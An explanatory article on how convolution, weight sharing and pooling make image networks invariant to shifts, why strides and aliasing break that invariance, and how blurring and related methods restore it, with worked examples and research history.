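# Shift invariance in convolutional networks, and why invariance to changes of meaning or relation is harder to build

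## What does it mean for a network to be invariant?

A neural network is invariant to a change in its input if the change leaves its output the same. The standard example is a shift, also called a translation. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when the animal sits further to the left, so a network that labels photographs should output "cat" both times. Convolutional networks, a family of neural networks designed for images, favour this result by applying one small filter at every position and then pooling the responses. Some other changes should also leave the output the same. A network that compares two shapes should still output "same" when another identical pair replaces the first, and the answer to a word problem about apples should not change when the children in it are renamed. For most changes of this kind, nobody has found a construction that does what convolution does for shifts.

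### Images, networks and training

A digital image is a grid of numbers, with one number per pixel for a grey picture and three for a colour picture (red, green and blue). A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, therefore has 150,528 numbers. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, a person notices nothing, yet every cell now holds the number that its left neighbour held.

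A neural network is a function that turns such numbers into an output, for instance a probability for each of a thousand kinds of object. Each of its layers multiplies the numbers from the layer before by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. An optimisation procedure trains the network by comparing its outputs with the right answers on many examples and nudging the weights to reduce the error. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, note that design choices can restrict which functions the weights can express, and that building in a symmetry is one such restriction.

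Most large models of the 2020s are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into pieces, such as fragments of words or patches of an image, and represents each piece as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each list with a weighted sum of contributions from all the pieces. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) describes this as message passing in which every piece is connected to every other and the weights depend on the pieces' content. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text.

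Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) describes the usual method for image networks, in which the training program crops each picture at a random size and position. Over time, the network receives the same object at many shifts and scales.

### Invariance, equivariance and the need to discriminate

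Write x for the input, T for a change to it and f for the network. Invariance is then the equation

f(Tx) = f(x),

and the cat that moves to the left without ceasing to be a cat is an example. Often, though, the output should move along with the input. Software that blurs the background in a video call has to mark which pixels belong to the person, and when the person leans to the right the marked region should go right as well. This is equivariance:

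f(Tx) = T′f(x),

where T′ is the change in the output that corresponds to T. The two need not be the same operation. If a network reports the coordinates of the cat's nose, a shift of the picture by ten pixels should simply add ten to one of the coordinates. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing.

Invariance alone is easy to achieve. A network that answers "cat" to every picture satisfies the first equation for every T, and *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) states formally that a constant representation achieves maximal invariance. Something similar happens in practice with untrained networks, which may give invariant predictions merely because their output is insensitive to the input, according to *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022). A high invariance score therefore means little until we know whether the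 network can tell different things apart. *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (2015) adds selectivity as a second requirement, meaning that a representation must distinguish any two images that are not transformations of each other.

The task determines which changes a network should ignore. A pathologist may put a tissue sample under the microscope either way up, so a classifier of these slides can safely treat mirror images as equivalent. Doing the same with road signs would be dangerous, because a reflection can change a sign's meaning. Both examples come from *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), which describes network design in terms of symmetry.

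### Groups and orbits

The changes that are easiest to build into a network form what mathematicians call a group: a set of transformations that can be combined and undone without leaving the set. Take four cells arranged in a ring, each holding a number, and let the transformations be shifts by 0, 1, 2 or 3 places. A shift by 3 followed by a shift by 2 moves everything five places, which on a ring of four is a shift by 1, again a member of the set. The shift by 0 changes nothing. A shift by 1 followed by a shift by 3 brings every number home, so each of the two undoes the other. (The formal definition also asks that the grouping of successive steps make no difference, which holds here.)

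The orbit of an input is everything the group can turn it into. Starting from (5, 2, 0, 0), the four shifts produce

(5, 2, 0, 0), (0, 5, 2, 0), (0, 0, 5, 2) and (2, 0, 0, 5).

The orbit of (1, 0, 1, 0) has two members, while the orbit of (1, 1, 1, 1) has only one. An invariant function gives every member of an orbit the same value, and a perfectly selective one gives different orbits different values.

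The ring matters because shifts on it can always be undone. In an ordinary photograph, a cat near the edge can slide out of the frame, and shifting the picture back won't restore the missing part. Shifts of real pictures form a group only as long as nothing important crosses the border.

### Built-in and learned, full and partial

*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) lists three sources of invariance: the architecture, data augmentation, and the variation already present in the training images. An invariance is built in when the architecture guarantees it for any weights and training data. The other two sources produce learned invariance, which the architecture does not guarantee.

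Invariance can also be full or partial. Azulay and Weiss call a recognition system fully invariant if it gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted version, and partially invariant if it does so only for patterns from the training set or similar to them. Their example of full invariance is a classifier that uses only an image's power spectrum, which records how strongly each fineness of detail is present but not where anything lies. Such a classifier lacks some selectivity, because a half-turn leaves the power spectrum unchanged, so it could not distinguish a 6 from a 9 that is the same shape upside down. Their example of partial invariance is a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, trained on shifted copies of its examples.

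Invariance that is built exactly into a network holds fully, even in regions of the input space that training never explored, which Lippmann and Hamprecht give as a main attraction of such designs. Learned invariance tends to be partial, and *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) explains why. Training with augmentation lowers the average error over the altered copies, and a network can reach a low average without being invariant. In the paper's experiment, networks trained on rotated handwritten digits gave steadier predictions across rotations of digits as training went on, but less steady predictions across rotations of clothing pictures. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* is somewhat more favorable to augmentation and reports that the learned invariance carries over "mildly" to unfamiliar data, but it also considers equivariant architectures the safer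 choice where invariance is critical. Neither result justifies relying on learned invariance for data very different from the training data.

### The problem of universals, 1947

The question predates convolutional networks. In 1943, the logician Walter Pitts and the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch published a logical model of nerve cells. In *How We Know Universals*, Pitts and McCulloch (1947) asked how a net of such cells could give the same output for a square anywhere in view, or for a chord at any pitch. "Universal" is the philosophers' word for what many particular things have in common, such as squareness. Pitts and McCulloch treated the question as a problem of circuit design and proposed two mechanisms.

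One of them averages over a group. Choose any measurement f that yields a number, apply it to every transformed version of the input, and take the mean:

a(x) = (1/N) Σ f(Tx), summed over all N transformations T in the group.

The average is invariant for any f, because shifting the input only reorders the terms of the sum. On the ring of four, let f be the product of the first two cells. For (5, 2, 0, 0) the four products are 10, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 2.5, and it is the same for every other shift of the pattern. For (5, 0, 2, 0) the mean is 0, so this f separates the two patterns. If f were the first cell alone, both means would be 1.75. Pitts and McCulloch saw that they needed a whole family of measurements to characterise a figure completely, in general with as many dimensions as the original input.

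Their worked example was hearing. Tones lie along a strip of the auditory cortex in order of pitch, with equal distances for equal intervals, so transposing a chord shifts its pattern of activity along the strip. A separate circuit for every shift would take implausibly many neurons, so they proposed a single circuit that receives the shifted versions one after another, and conjectured that the brain's alpha rhythm does the scanning. The proof of invariance does not depend on the anatomy, which they offered as a hypothesis for others to test.

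The other mechanism brings each input to a standard form. When a square appears off to one side, the eyes turn until it is centred, and the image on the retina is then the same wherever the square began. Pitts and McCulloch suggested that a midbrain structure, the superior colliculus, computes the centre of brightness and drives the eye muscles until that centre lies on the line of sight. In their general version, one member of the orbit serves as the standard. The system measures how far the input is from it, applies a transformation that reduces the difference, and repeats until no difference is left. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (Dehghani, 2026) reports a small simulation of such a feedback loop, in which twelve corrections reduced an error in pose from 0.56 to 0.0038.

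This is now called canonicalization, or canonization. On the ring, one could rotate every pattern until its largest number comes first, which turns all four members of the orbit above into (5, 2, 0, 0). But when two numbers nearly tie for largest, a tiny change in the input can produce a quite different result. The pattern (5, 2, 4.9, 0) stays where it is, but if the 4.9 is raised to 5.1, the standard form becomes (5.1, 0, 5, 2). Dehghani lists such jumps among the method's failures, along with symmetrical objects that have several equally good standard poses.

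### Both mechanisms in current use

Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*, apply averaging to networks that others have trained to predict how physical systems develop. One test case is a simulation of two reacting chemicals on a square grid whose edges wrap round, so that shifts form a group just as on the ring. Instead of computing the full average, they shifted the input by one random amount at each time step, ran the network and shifted the prediction back. In runs that began at step 50, this reduced the error fifty steps later from 0.530 to 0.357, on a scale where 1 is about as bad as always predicting the mean. A network that was already exactly equivariant would have gained nothing. Averaging also gave no improvement on a simulation of shearing fluids, where the starting states broke the symmetry of the equations.

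Software can also put a picture into a standard form before classifying it. The FoCal system, described in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025), generates altered versions of a picture, such as rotated or recoloured ones, and uses two existing models trained on vast numbers of images to score how typical each version looks. It then passes the most typical version to an ordinary classifier. Singhal and colleagues warn that an invariant answer can still be wrong, because the classifier will misclassify every version of the picture if the chosen one is unfamiliar to it. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) also ranks candidate versions by a score, but skips the procedure for pictures that do not need it.

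The choice between the two mechanisms depends partly on computation. Averaging runs the network once for every transformation, which is impractical for all but very small groups, whereas a standard form needs a single run. Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *When and How to Canonize*, compared upper bounds on each method's error on new data. The bounds for standard forms are at best equal to those for averaging and at worst, when the standard form jumps as in the near-tie above, no better than those for a network with no invariance. Sverdlov and colleagues concede that the bounds may be loose, but averaging also did better in several of their experiments.

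### Four changes, from easy to hard

| Change | What should stay the same | A similar change that must register |
|---|---|---|
| A handwritten digit moves to another place on the page | The name of the digit | Another digit takes its place |
| An object turns round | The name of the object | An arrow on a sign turns to point the other way |
| A pair of identical shapes gives way to another identical pair | The answer "same" | Only one of the two shapes changes |
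| A word problem gets new names | The numerical answer | A quantity in the problem changes |

Moving the digit follows the same rule in every picture, which is to shift all pixels by the same amount. It is also a clean test of invariance. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) describes networks trained on digits in a single location and then tested on the same digits all over the canvas.

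Rotating a flat drawing on a table only rearranges the pixels in its image, and rotations in the plane form a group. Turning a real chair reveals a side that was hidden before, and rearranging the first picture's pixels cannot produce that side. Singhal and colleagues therefore count changes of viewpoint among the transformations that cannot be undone, and for those their method offers approximate invariance without a guarantee.

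For the pair of shapes and the word problem, there isn't even a rule for making the changes. Two squares may be replaced by two stars or two scribbles, and "Anna" by "Tariq" or "the baker", but no fixed operation on pixels or letters covers all such replacements. This is the main reason the constructions that work for shifts are hard to apply to them.

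## How do convolution and pooling make a network ignore shifts?

Convolutional networks rely on shifts following the same rule in every picture. Each filter's responses form a grid called a feature map, and when the picture moves, the responses move with it. Adding up the whole grid, or keeping only its largest value, then discards the information about where each response came from.

### One filter at every position

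A filter is a small set of weights, for instance nine of them for a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. The network lays the filter over one patch, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the products, usually together with a constant called the bias. It repeats this one pixel further on, with the same weights, until it has covered the picture. For a single row of pixels x and a filter with weights w[k], the response at position i is

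y[i] = Σ w[k] x[i + k], summed over the few values of k that the filter covers.

This operation is a convolution. Mathematicians define it with x[i − k], which reverses the filter, but the choice makes no difference to the network because training finds the weights. Each response then passes through a nonlinear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

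A row of eight pixels, numbered 0 to 7, has its ends joined like the ring of four above. The filter y[i] = x[i + 1] − x[i] has two weights, −1 and 1, and gives a positive response wherever brightness increases from left to right. We apply it first to a bright bar two pixels wide, then to the same bar shifted one place to the right.

| Step | Bar in its first position | Bar shifted one place right |
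|---|---|---|
| Input | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Filter response | (0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Negatives set to zero | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Sum | 1 | 1 |

When the bar moves one place to the right, the feature map moves with it, so the feature map is equivariant. The sum stays the same, so it is invariant.

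### Why the feature map moves with the picture

The proof takes one line. Let T shift the row by s places to the right, so that (Tx)[i] = x[i − s], with positions counted round the ring. Applying the filter to the shifted row gives

Σ w[k] (Tx)[i + k] = Σ w[k] x[i + k − s] = y[i − s],

and y[i − s] is the old feature map shifted by s places. Filtering and shifting can therefore happen in either order with the same result; in mathematical terms, they commute. The argument depends on the weights being the same everywhere. If the filter had its own weights w[i, k] at each position i, the shifted bar would meet different weights from the ones it met before, and nothing would guarantee the same response.

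The nonlinear function treats every position alike, so it commutes with shifts too. A second layer can then take the first feature map as its input. Writing f for the first layer and g for the second,

g(f(Tx)) = g(T f(x)) = T g(f(x)),

and the same reasoning extends to any number of layers. Real layers contain many filters and so produce many feature maps. A filter in the next layer reads the same small neighbourhood in several of these maps at once, but since all the maps move together, the result still holds.

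### Global pooling

Global pooling replaces an entire feature map by one number, its sum, average or maximum. If r is the feature map for the original picture, the map for the shifted one is r[i − s], and

Σ r[i − s] = Σ r[i], summed over all positions i,

because i − s runs once round the ring whenever i does. The two sums contain the same numbers in a different order. A final classifier that receives only these totals, one from each feature map, has to give the same answer for both pictures, whatever its weights are. Azulay and Weiss give this proof for any response that moves with the image, and conclude that a network which never skips a position is fully invariant. Many networks do skip positions to save computation (a stride), and ordinary photographs have borders where a ring has none. Both weaken the guarantee.

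Global pooling is an efficient case of the averaging that Pitts and McCulloch proposed. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, write a simple convolutional network on d pixels as

f(x) = (1/d) Σ a_j Σ σ(w_j · T_s x),

where the inner sum runs over all d shifts T_s, the outer one over the filters w_j, σ is the nonlinear function and the a_j are the weights of the final classifier. Moving the picture under a fixed filter has the same effect as moving the filter over a fixed picture, so a single run of the network produces all the terms.

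The nonlinear function is essential here. Without it, the sum of a feature map would be

Σ y[i] = (Σ w[k]) × (Σ x[i]),

which depends only on the total brightness of the picture. For the filter in the example, whose weights add up to zero, it would be 0 for every possible row. Even with the nonlinear function, one filter tells the classifier little: a bar four pixels wide, (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), also gives a sum of 1. A second filter can separate the two bars. If it adds three neighbouring pixels, subtracts 2 and sets negatives to zero, its responses sum to 0 for the narrow bar and to 2 for the wide one. This is the family of measurements that Pitts and McCulloch saw they would need, except that a network learns its measurements from examples.

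### Local pooling and stacked layers

Pooling over the whole picture straight after the first layer would discard how features are arranged, so a letter A and a jumble of the same strokes could produce the same totals. Networks therefore usually pool in small steps, with more filters between them.

Local max-pooling replaces each small block of responses with its largest value. The eight positions in the example form two blocks, 0 to 3 and 4 to 7. The bar in its first position produces a response at position 1, so the pooled result is (1, 0). The result stays the same if the bar moves right by one or two pixels. If it moves by three, the response reaches position 4, in the other block, and the result becomes (0, 1). If the response had started at position 3, moving one pixel would have changed the result. A block of four therefore allows at most three pixels of movement without a change in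 the result, and sometimes none.

Pooling between layers lets a filter in the next layer detect a rough arrangement of features without requiring exact positions. Filters in later layers also cover more of the image. A 3-by-3 filter on top of another covers 5 by 5 pixels of the input. If a layer between them pools 2-by-2 blocks, it covers 8 by 8. Early filters can respond to edges and later ones to combinations of edges. Global pooling comes at the end, when each response already describes a larger part of an object.

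### Whole pixels only

The proofs above assume that the picture moves by a whole number of pixels. A real object can also move by half a pixel, which changes the values the camera records, not just their positions. McGreivy and Hakim (2022), in *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations*, give a small example. Their edge detector doubles the difference between neighbouring pixels, subtracts 1 and sets negatives to zero, which turns (0, 0, 1, 1) into (0, 1, 0, 0). When the edge moves right by half a pixel, one pixel becomes half dark and half light, and the row becomes (0, 0, 0.5, 1). Each of the two differences is now 0.5, which doubles to 1 and falls to zero after the subtraction, so the output is zero everywhere and the edge goes undetected.

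The filter from the eight-pixel example subtracts nothing and is less affected by such a shift. When the bar moves half a pixel to the right, it becomes (0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), and the filter gives two responses of 0.5, which still add up to 1. But the feature map is no longer a shifted copy of the old one, and a later layer may treat two weak responses quite differently from one strong one. McGreivy and Hakim conclude that no pixel-based system can be exactly equivariant to continuous movement, because sampling a scene into pixels loses information about it.

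### What sharing weights saves

Suppose a layer applies 64 filters to the 224-by-224 colour picture from before, which contains 150,528 numbers. Each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in all three colours, so it has 27 weights and a bias, and the layer has 64 × 28 = 1,792 adjustable numbers. Each filter gives one response per pixel, so the 64 feature maps contain about 3.2 million responses. In a fully connected layer, every output has a separate weight for every input. The table compares three ways of producing the same number of responses.

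| Type of layer | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | about 483 billion |
| Small patches, with separate weights at every position | about 90 million |
| Small patches, with shared weights (convolution) | 1,792 |

Restricting each response to a small patch reduces the number of weights by a factor of about 5,400. Sharing weights across positions reduces it by a further factor of 50,176, the number of positions in the picture. Only the sharing makes the layer equivariant. A layer with separate weights at every position could learn to detect an edge on the left of the picture and miss the same edge on the right. Sharing does not reduce the arithmetic, so the convolutional layer still performs nearly 87 million multiplications for each picture.

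### How many fewer examples are needed

Having fewer adjustable weights does not prove that a network will learn from fewer examples, although we might expect it to. Theorists have calculated the reduction in examples for simpler learners, mainly kernel methods, which predict the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples.

Mei and colleagues studied images made of a single row of d pixels with its ends joined, and targets that don't change when the row is shifted. They compared ordinary learners with ones that average over all d shifts. To fit a polynomial of degree ℓ in the pixel values, the ordinary learner needs far more than d^ℓ examples, while the invariant one needs far more than d^(ℓ−1). For a row of 1,000 pixels and a polynomial of degree 2, this factor of d reduces the scale from a million examples to a thousand. When examples are plentiful and the size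 of the network is the limit, invariance reduces the number of hidden units needed by the same factor.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The images are random, drawn evenly from a sphere or from all patterns of +1 and −1, so they look like noise rather than photographs. The learners are kernel methods or networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. Their filters are as wide as the whole image, and Mei and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out the small filters of real convolutional networks. The factor of d therefore shows roughly how the saving grows with image size, but it is a poor forecast of the saving in any particular network.

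The result in Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, covers many more groups and kinds of data. For a finite group G, they show that n examples are worth n × |G|, where |G| is the number of transformations in the group. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels with joined edges has 784 different shifts, so each example counts as 784. In the basic case, the learner's excess error shrinks in proportion to

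(1 / (n |G|))^(s / (s + d/2)),

where d is now the dimension of the space of inputs and s measures how smooth the target is, roughly by how many times one can differentiate it. Up to a constant factor, no other method does better in the worst case. But the theorem requires s to exceed d/2. If the pictures filled the whole space of 784 pixel values, the target would need nearly 400 derivatives, which is hard to believe of a function that separates cats from dogs. The condition is milder if real pictures occupy a space of much lower dimension.

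Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, also found that invariance reduces the number of examples needed by a factor equal to the size of the group, but only once the sample is large enough. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021) analyses kernels built from small patches, which are closer to real networks. It finds that global pooling reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of up to the number of positions, reaching that maximum only in an extreme case.

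The timing of the averaging also matters. Mei and colleagues show that training an ordinary kernel method on every shifted copy of its examples is mathematically equivalent to building the invariance in, and saves just as many examples. Averaging the method's outputs over shifts only after training doesn't significantly reduce the number of examples needed, even though the resulting predictor is exactly invariant.

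### From the cat's cortex to a digit reader

The combination of filtering and pooling came from neurophysiology. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from single nerve cells in anaesthetised cats while projecting slits and edges of light onto a screen. They classified 233 of 303 cells as simple. These cells responded well to a slit only if it had the right orientation and position, and turning it by five or ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly. The other 70 cells, which they called complex, also required a particular orientation but were much less sensitive to position.

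To explain the difference, Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell receives signals from many simple cells with the same preferred orientation and slightly different positions. In this arrangement, which is local pooling, an edge anywhere in the area would excite at least one of the simple cells, and through it the complex cell. They speculated that a later cell, fed by many complex cells, could respond to a whole shape over a range of positions, so the brain would not need thousands of separate cells for each shape. Their recordings establish that complex cells keep responding when an edge shifts, but the wiring was a hypothesis, and they warned against taking their diagrams literally.

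Fukushima's *Neocognitron* (1980) turned the idea into a working computer model. The neocognitron alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells, named after the simple and complex cells. The S-cells in a plane apply the same input weights at different positions, so a plane is what later researchers called a feature map. A C-cell responds strongly whenever at least one S-cell in its neighbourhood does. Fukushima explains the stacking with the letter A. S-cells in the first layer respond to its peak and to the junctions of its crossbar. C-cells allow each of these features to move a little, and an S-cell in the next layer responds only if the features appear in about the right arrangement. In the last layer, each plane has a single C-cell that covers the entire input.

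The network learned from unlabeled pictures of digits. For each picture, the program chose the most active S-cells, at most one from each plane, and strengthened the inputs that had excited them. It then copied each change to all the other cells in the same plane, which kept their weights equal. Fukushima acknowledged that nobody knew whether synapses in a real brain could change together in this way.

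In the main simulation, the program presented the digits 0 to 4 on a grid of 16 by 16 pixels, twenty times each, in random positions. Afterwards each digit activated its own output cell, and Fukushima reported that the response was "not affected by the pattern's position at all". Five digits on a small grid are weak evidence for such a general claim. A trial with all ten digits also succeeded, but only with carefully adjusted settings. Elsewhere in the paper, Fukushima makes the safer claim that position has little effect on the response. The deeper planes contain fewer cells, spaced further apart, so the network skips positions and the proof for global pooling does not apply.

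Speech recognition has the same problem with shifts in time, since a recogniser should identify a "b" whether it comes slightly early or late in a recording. Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues (1989), in *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*, built a network to distinguish "b", "d" and "g" in Japanese speech. Its input was 150 milliseconds of sound, divided into 15 frames with 16 frequency measurements each. Units in the first layer took input from three frames at a time, and units in the second layer took input from five frames of the first layer's output. The output layer then summed the evidence over time. During training, the program calculated a correction to the weights at each time step and applied the average correction at every step, so that the weights stayed the same across time steps.

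The network correctly identified 98.5 percent of 1,946 test sounds, compared with 93.7 percent for the best hidden Markov model, a statistical method then popular in speech recognition. The network also identified an example correctly after Waibel and colleagues shifted it by 30 milliseconds in either direction. But when they shifted all the training sounds by 20 milliseconds, the error rate rose by 2.6 percent. They attributed this to the edges of the recording window, where a shift can cut off part of a sound.

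The same year, a team at AT&T Bell Laboratories applied shared weights to handwritten zip codes from the post office in Buffalo, New York. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, describes a network that alternates feature detection and pooling, as the neocognitron does, but learns from labelled examples by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributes to the error. Its first layer has four feature maps of 24 by 24 units. All 576 units in a map share one bias and the same 25 weights, which cover a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The next layer averages blocks of 2 by 2 responses, and the network then repeats both steps with twelve feature maps. Le Cun and colleagues argued that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful elsewhere, and that the positions of later features can be less exact.

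The network misclassified 3.4 percent of 2,707 handwritten and printed test digits. Excluding the most doubtful 9 percent of the handwritten digits lowered its error rate on the rest to 1 percent, but the team chose the cutoff using the test digits themselves.

The network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 adjustable parameters, 1,930 of them in the fully connected final layer. That layer has a separate weight for each of the 4 by 4 positions in the last twelve maps, so the network's output can depend on where a feature lies. Le Cun and colleagues therefore claimed only "a certain level of shift invariance". Their results hardly tested it, because software had already found each digit on the envelope and scaled it to fit a 16 by 16 pixel frame.

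## Why can a one-pixel shift still change the answer?

Convolutional networks rarely keep every response, because many layers use a stride of 2 to save memory and computation. These layers keep only every second response in each direction and discard three quarters of the feature map. The proof for global pooling assumes that every position is kept. When some are discarded, a one-pixel shift can move a strong response from a discarded position to a kept one.

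### Every second response

In the eight-pixel example, the bar produced the feature map (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) in its first position and (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) after moving one pixel to the right. Both maps add up to 1. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps only positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, which leaves (0, 0, 0, 0) before the shift and (0, 1, 0, 0) after it. The sums are now 0 and 1, so a classifier that receives only the sum cannot detect the bar in its first position. If the bar moves by another pixel, the response lands on position 3 and the sum returns to 0.

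A short formula explains the difference. For any feature map r on the ring,

r[0] + r[2] + r[4] + r[6] = ½ (Σ r[i] + Σ (−1)^i r[i]).

The ordinary total, Σ r[i], stays the same when the picture moves, but the alternating sum, Σ (−1)^i r[i], changes sign with every one-pixel shift. The sum over the kept positions is half of the total plus the alternating sum, so it survives a one-pixel shift unchanged only if the alternating sum is zero. In the example, the total is 1 and the alternating sum goes from −1 to +1, so the sum over the kept positions goes from 0 to 1.

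The alternating sum measures how much of the finest possible ripple, (1, −1, 1, −1, …), the feature map contains. Sampling this ripple at the even positions gives a constant row of 1s, and sampling it at the odd positions gives a constant row of −1s. This is an example of aliasing, in which detail too fine for the sampling grid appears as a coarser pattern that was not in the original signal. Aliasing also makes wheels seem to spin backwards in films. According to the sampling theorem, samples determine a signal completely if there are at least two of them for every cycle of its finest ripple. To meet this condition with a stride of 2, the ripples in a feature map must be at least four pixels long. A single spike, like the one in the example, contains ripples of every length down to two pixels.

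### Shiftable feature maps

A stride need not do any harm if the feature map is smooth enough. Azulay and Weiss call a feature detector "shiftable" if linear interpolation from the kept positions x_i can recover its response at every position x, including the skipped ones:

r(x) = Σ B(x − x_i) r(x_i), summed over the kept positions,

where B is a fixed interpolation curve. The sampling theorem implies that this works only when the kept positions are close enough together for the finest detail in r. Adding up both sides over all x gives

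Σ r(x) = K Σ r(x_i),

where K is the sum of the curve B and does not depend on the picture. The total on the left stays the same under shifts, so the sum over the kept positions must stay the same too, even though the individual kept responses change.

The word comes from *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms* (Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues, 1992), which found the same instability in wavelet transforms, a way of splitting a picture into coarse and fine detail. The paper warned that when a system combines convolution with subsampling, its output follows a shift in the input exactly only if the shift is a multiple of every subsampling factor. These factors multiply in a deep network, so after five layers with a stride of 2, this holds only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. Azulay and Weiss put the combined factor at 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a large network for classifying photographs,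 so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

Whether a detector is shiftable depends on how sharply its response changes with position. At a stride of 2, a detector that responds only when an eye is exactly at the centre of its patch will miss half the positions along a line, while one whose response fades gradually over several pixels may lose nothing. Azulay and Weiss extend the result to pictures in which different regions move by different amounts, as when an animal changes its posture, provided that each detector's patch and response stay within one region.

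### The one-pixel experiment

To find out how often this matters, Azulay and Weiss tested six publicly available networks, including versions of VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2. The pictures were 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into a thousand categories. They made pairs of nearly identical pictures by four procedures:

- They cut out a random square, resized it to the network's input size, and then moved the square by one pixel diagonally.
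- They shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same with a background blended from the colours of the photograph.
- They left the small photograph in place on black and enlarged it by one pixel.

People could not see the difference between the two pictures in a pair, but the networks' top answer changed in up to about 30 percent of cases. The highest figures came from small photographs on artificial backgrounds. When the cropped square moved, ResNet50's answer changed for 6 percent of pictures in one published version of the network and 14 percent in another. The probability of ResNet50's top label also moved by 4 to 9 percentage points on average, so near-ties between two labels do not explain the whole effect. Azulay and Weiss did not search for the most damaging shift for each picture, which an attacker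 would do.

They also trained simple classifiers on the responses of intermediate layers. With early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the classifier's answer less than 5 percent of the time. The rate rose with depth, as expected if each stride further reduces shift invariance.

The clearest evidence that strides cause these changes comes from two smaller networks, one with strides and one without, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten categories. Both classified about 80 percent of the pictures correctly, but the network without strides never changed its answer after a shift, even for shrunken pictures on a black background, a kind of image absent from its training data.

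Removing the strides from a large network greatly increases the computation it needs. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, reports that for a version of VGG, the computation grows by factors of 4, 16, 64 and 256 in successive groups of layers.

### The photographer's bias

The ImageNet networks had all trained on random crops, so they were as likely to receive a picture as a copy of it shifted by one pixel. Their structure did not guarantee shift invariance, and they did not learn it from this training either. Azulay and Weiss explain that training rewards a network for giving consistent answers on the training pictures, which it can do without being consistent on others.

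The training pictures show objects in a narrow range of positions and sizes, because photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes of the dogs in ImageNet's Tibetan terrier category by hand and found that almost every picture was a close-up of a face in the centre. Object sizes and positions were strongly biased across the rest of ImageNet too. A network can fit such pictures perfectly and still be sensitive to shifts of a small dog in the corner.

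Two tests support this explanation. When the photograph on the background was about 220 pixels wide, close to the size the networks normally take, a one-pixel change altered the answer about 10 percent of the time. At 100 pixels, it altered the modern networks' answers about 30 percent of the time. In the other test, Azulay and Weiss used ordinary crops and measured how closely each picture resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. The answer hardly ever changed for the most typical pictures, but it changed almost 30 percent of the time for the least typical. Unusual pictures may also be harder to classify, but resemblance to the training pictures predicted stability better than the networks' confidence did.

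More data augmentation helped mainly on images like the augmented ones. On CIFAR-10, training with shrunken pictures on a black background made a network less sensitive to shifts in such pictures, and training with enlarged crops did the same for enlarged crops. Azulay and Weiss saw no evidence that either network had learned to ignore shifts in general.

### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy for aliasing in signal engineering is to blur a signal before sampling it. Early networks did this through average pooling, but later designers preferred max-pooling because it gave better accuracy. Zhang showed how to combine max-pooling with blurring. Max-pooling with a stride of 2 is equivalent to taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second result, so the blur can be applied between those two steps.

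His example is the row (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Taking the larger value of each pair gives (0, 1, 0, 1), but if the row moves by one pixel, the pairs change and the result is (1, 1, 1, 1). The sums are 2 and 4. With a blur that replaces each maximum by a weighted average of itself and its neighbours (weights ¼, ½, ¼), the results are (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75). Both add up to 3 because these weights remove the alternating ripple completely.

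Zhang measured consistency, the share of pictures that receive the same label at two random shifts. In ResNet50 on ImageNet, his widest blur raised consistency from 89.20 to 91.31 percent. Accuracy also rose, from 76.16 to 77.04 percent, although blurring removes information. Consistency rose more, from 88.1 to 98.1 percent, when he used the widest blur in a CIFAR-10 network that had never trained on shifted pictures. Blurring added at most 12.3 percent more computation in his timing test.

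In another experiment, Zhang let training adjust the blur. Consistency with the five-weight filter fell from 98.4 to 97.3 percent, while accuracy held steady. Training does not reward an invariance that isn't needed for the training pictures, so a network may unlearn one that its designer built in.
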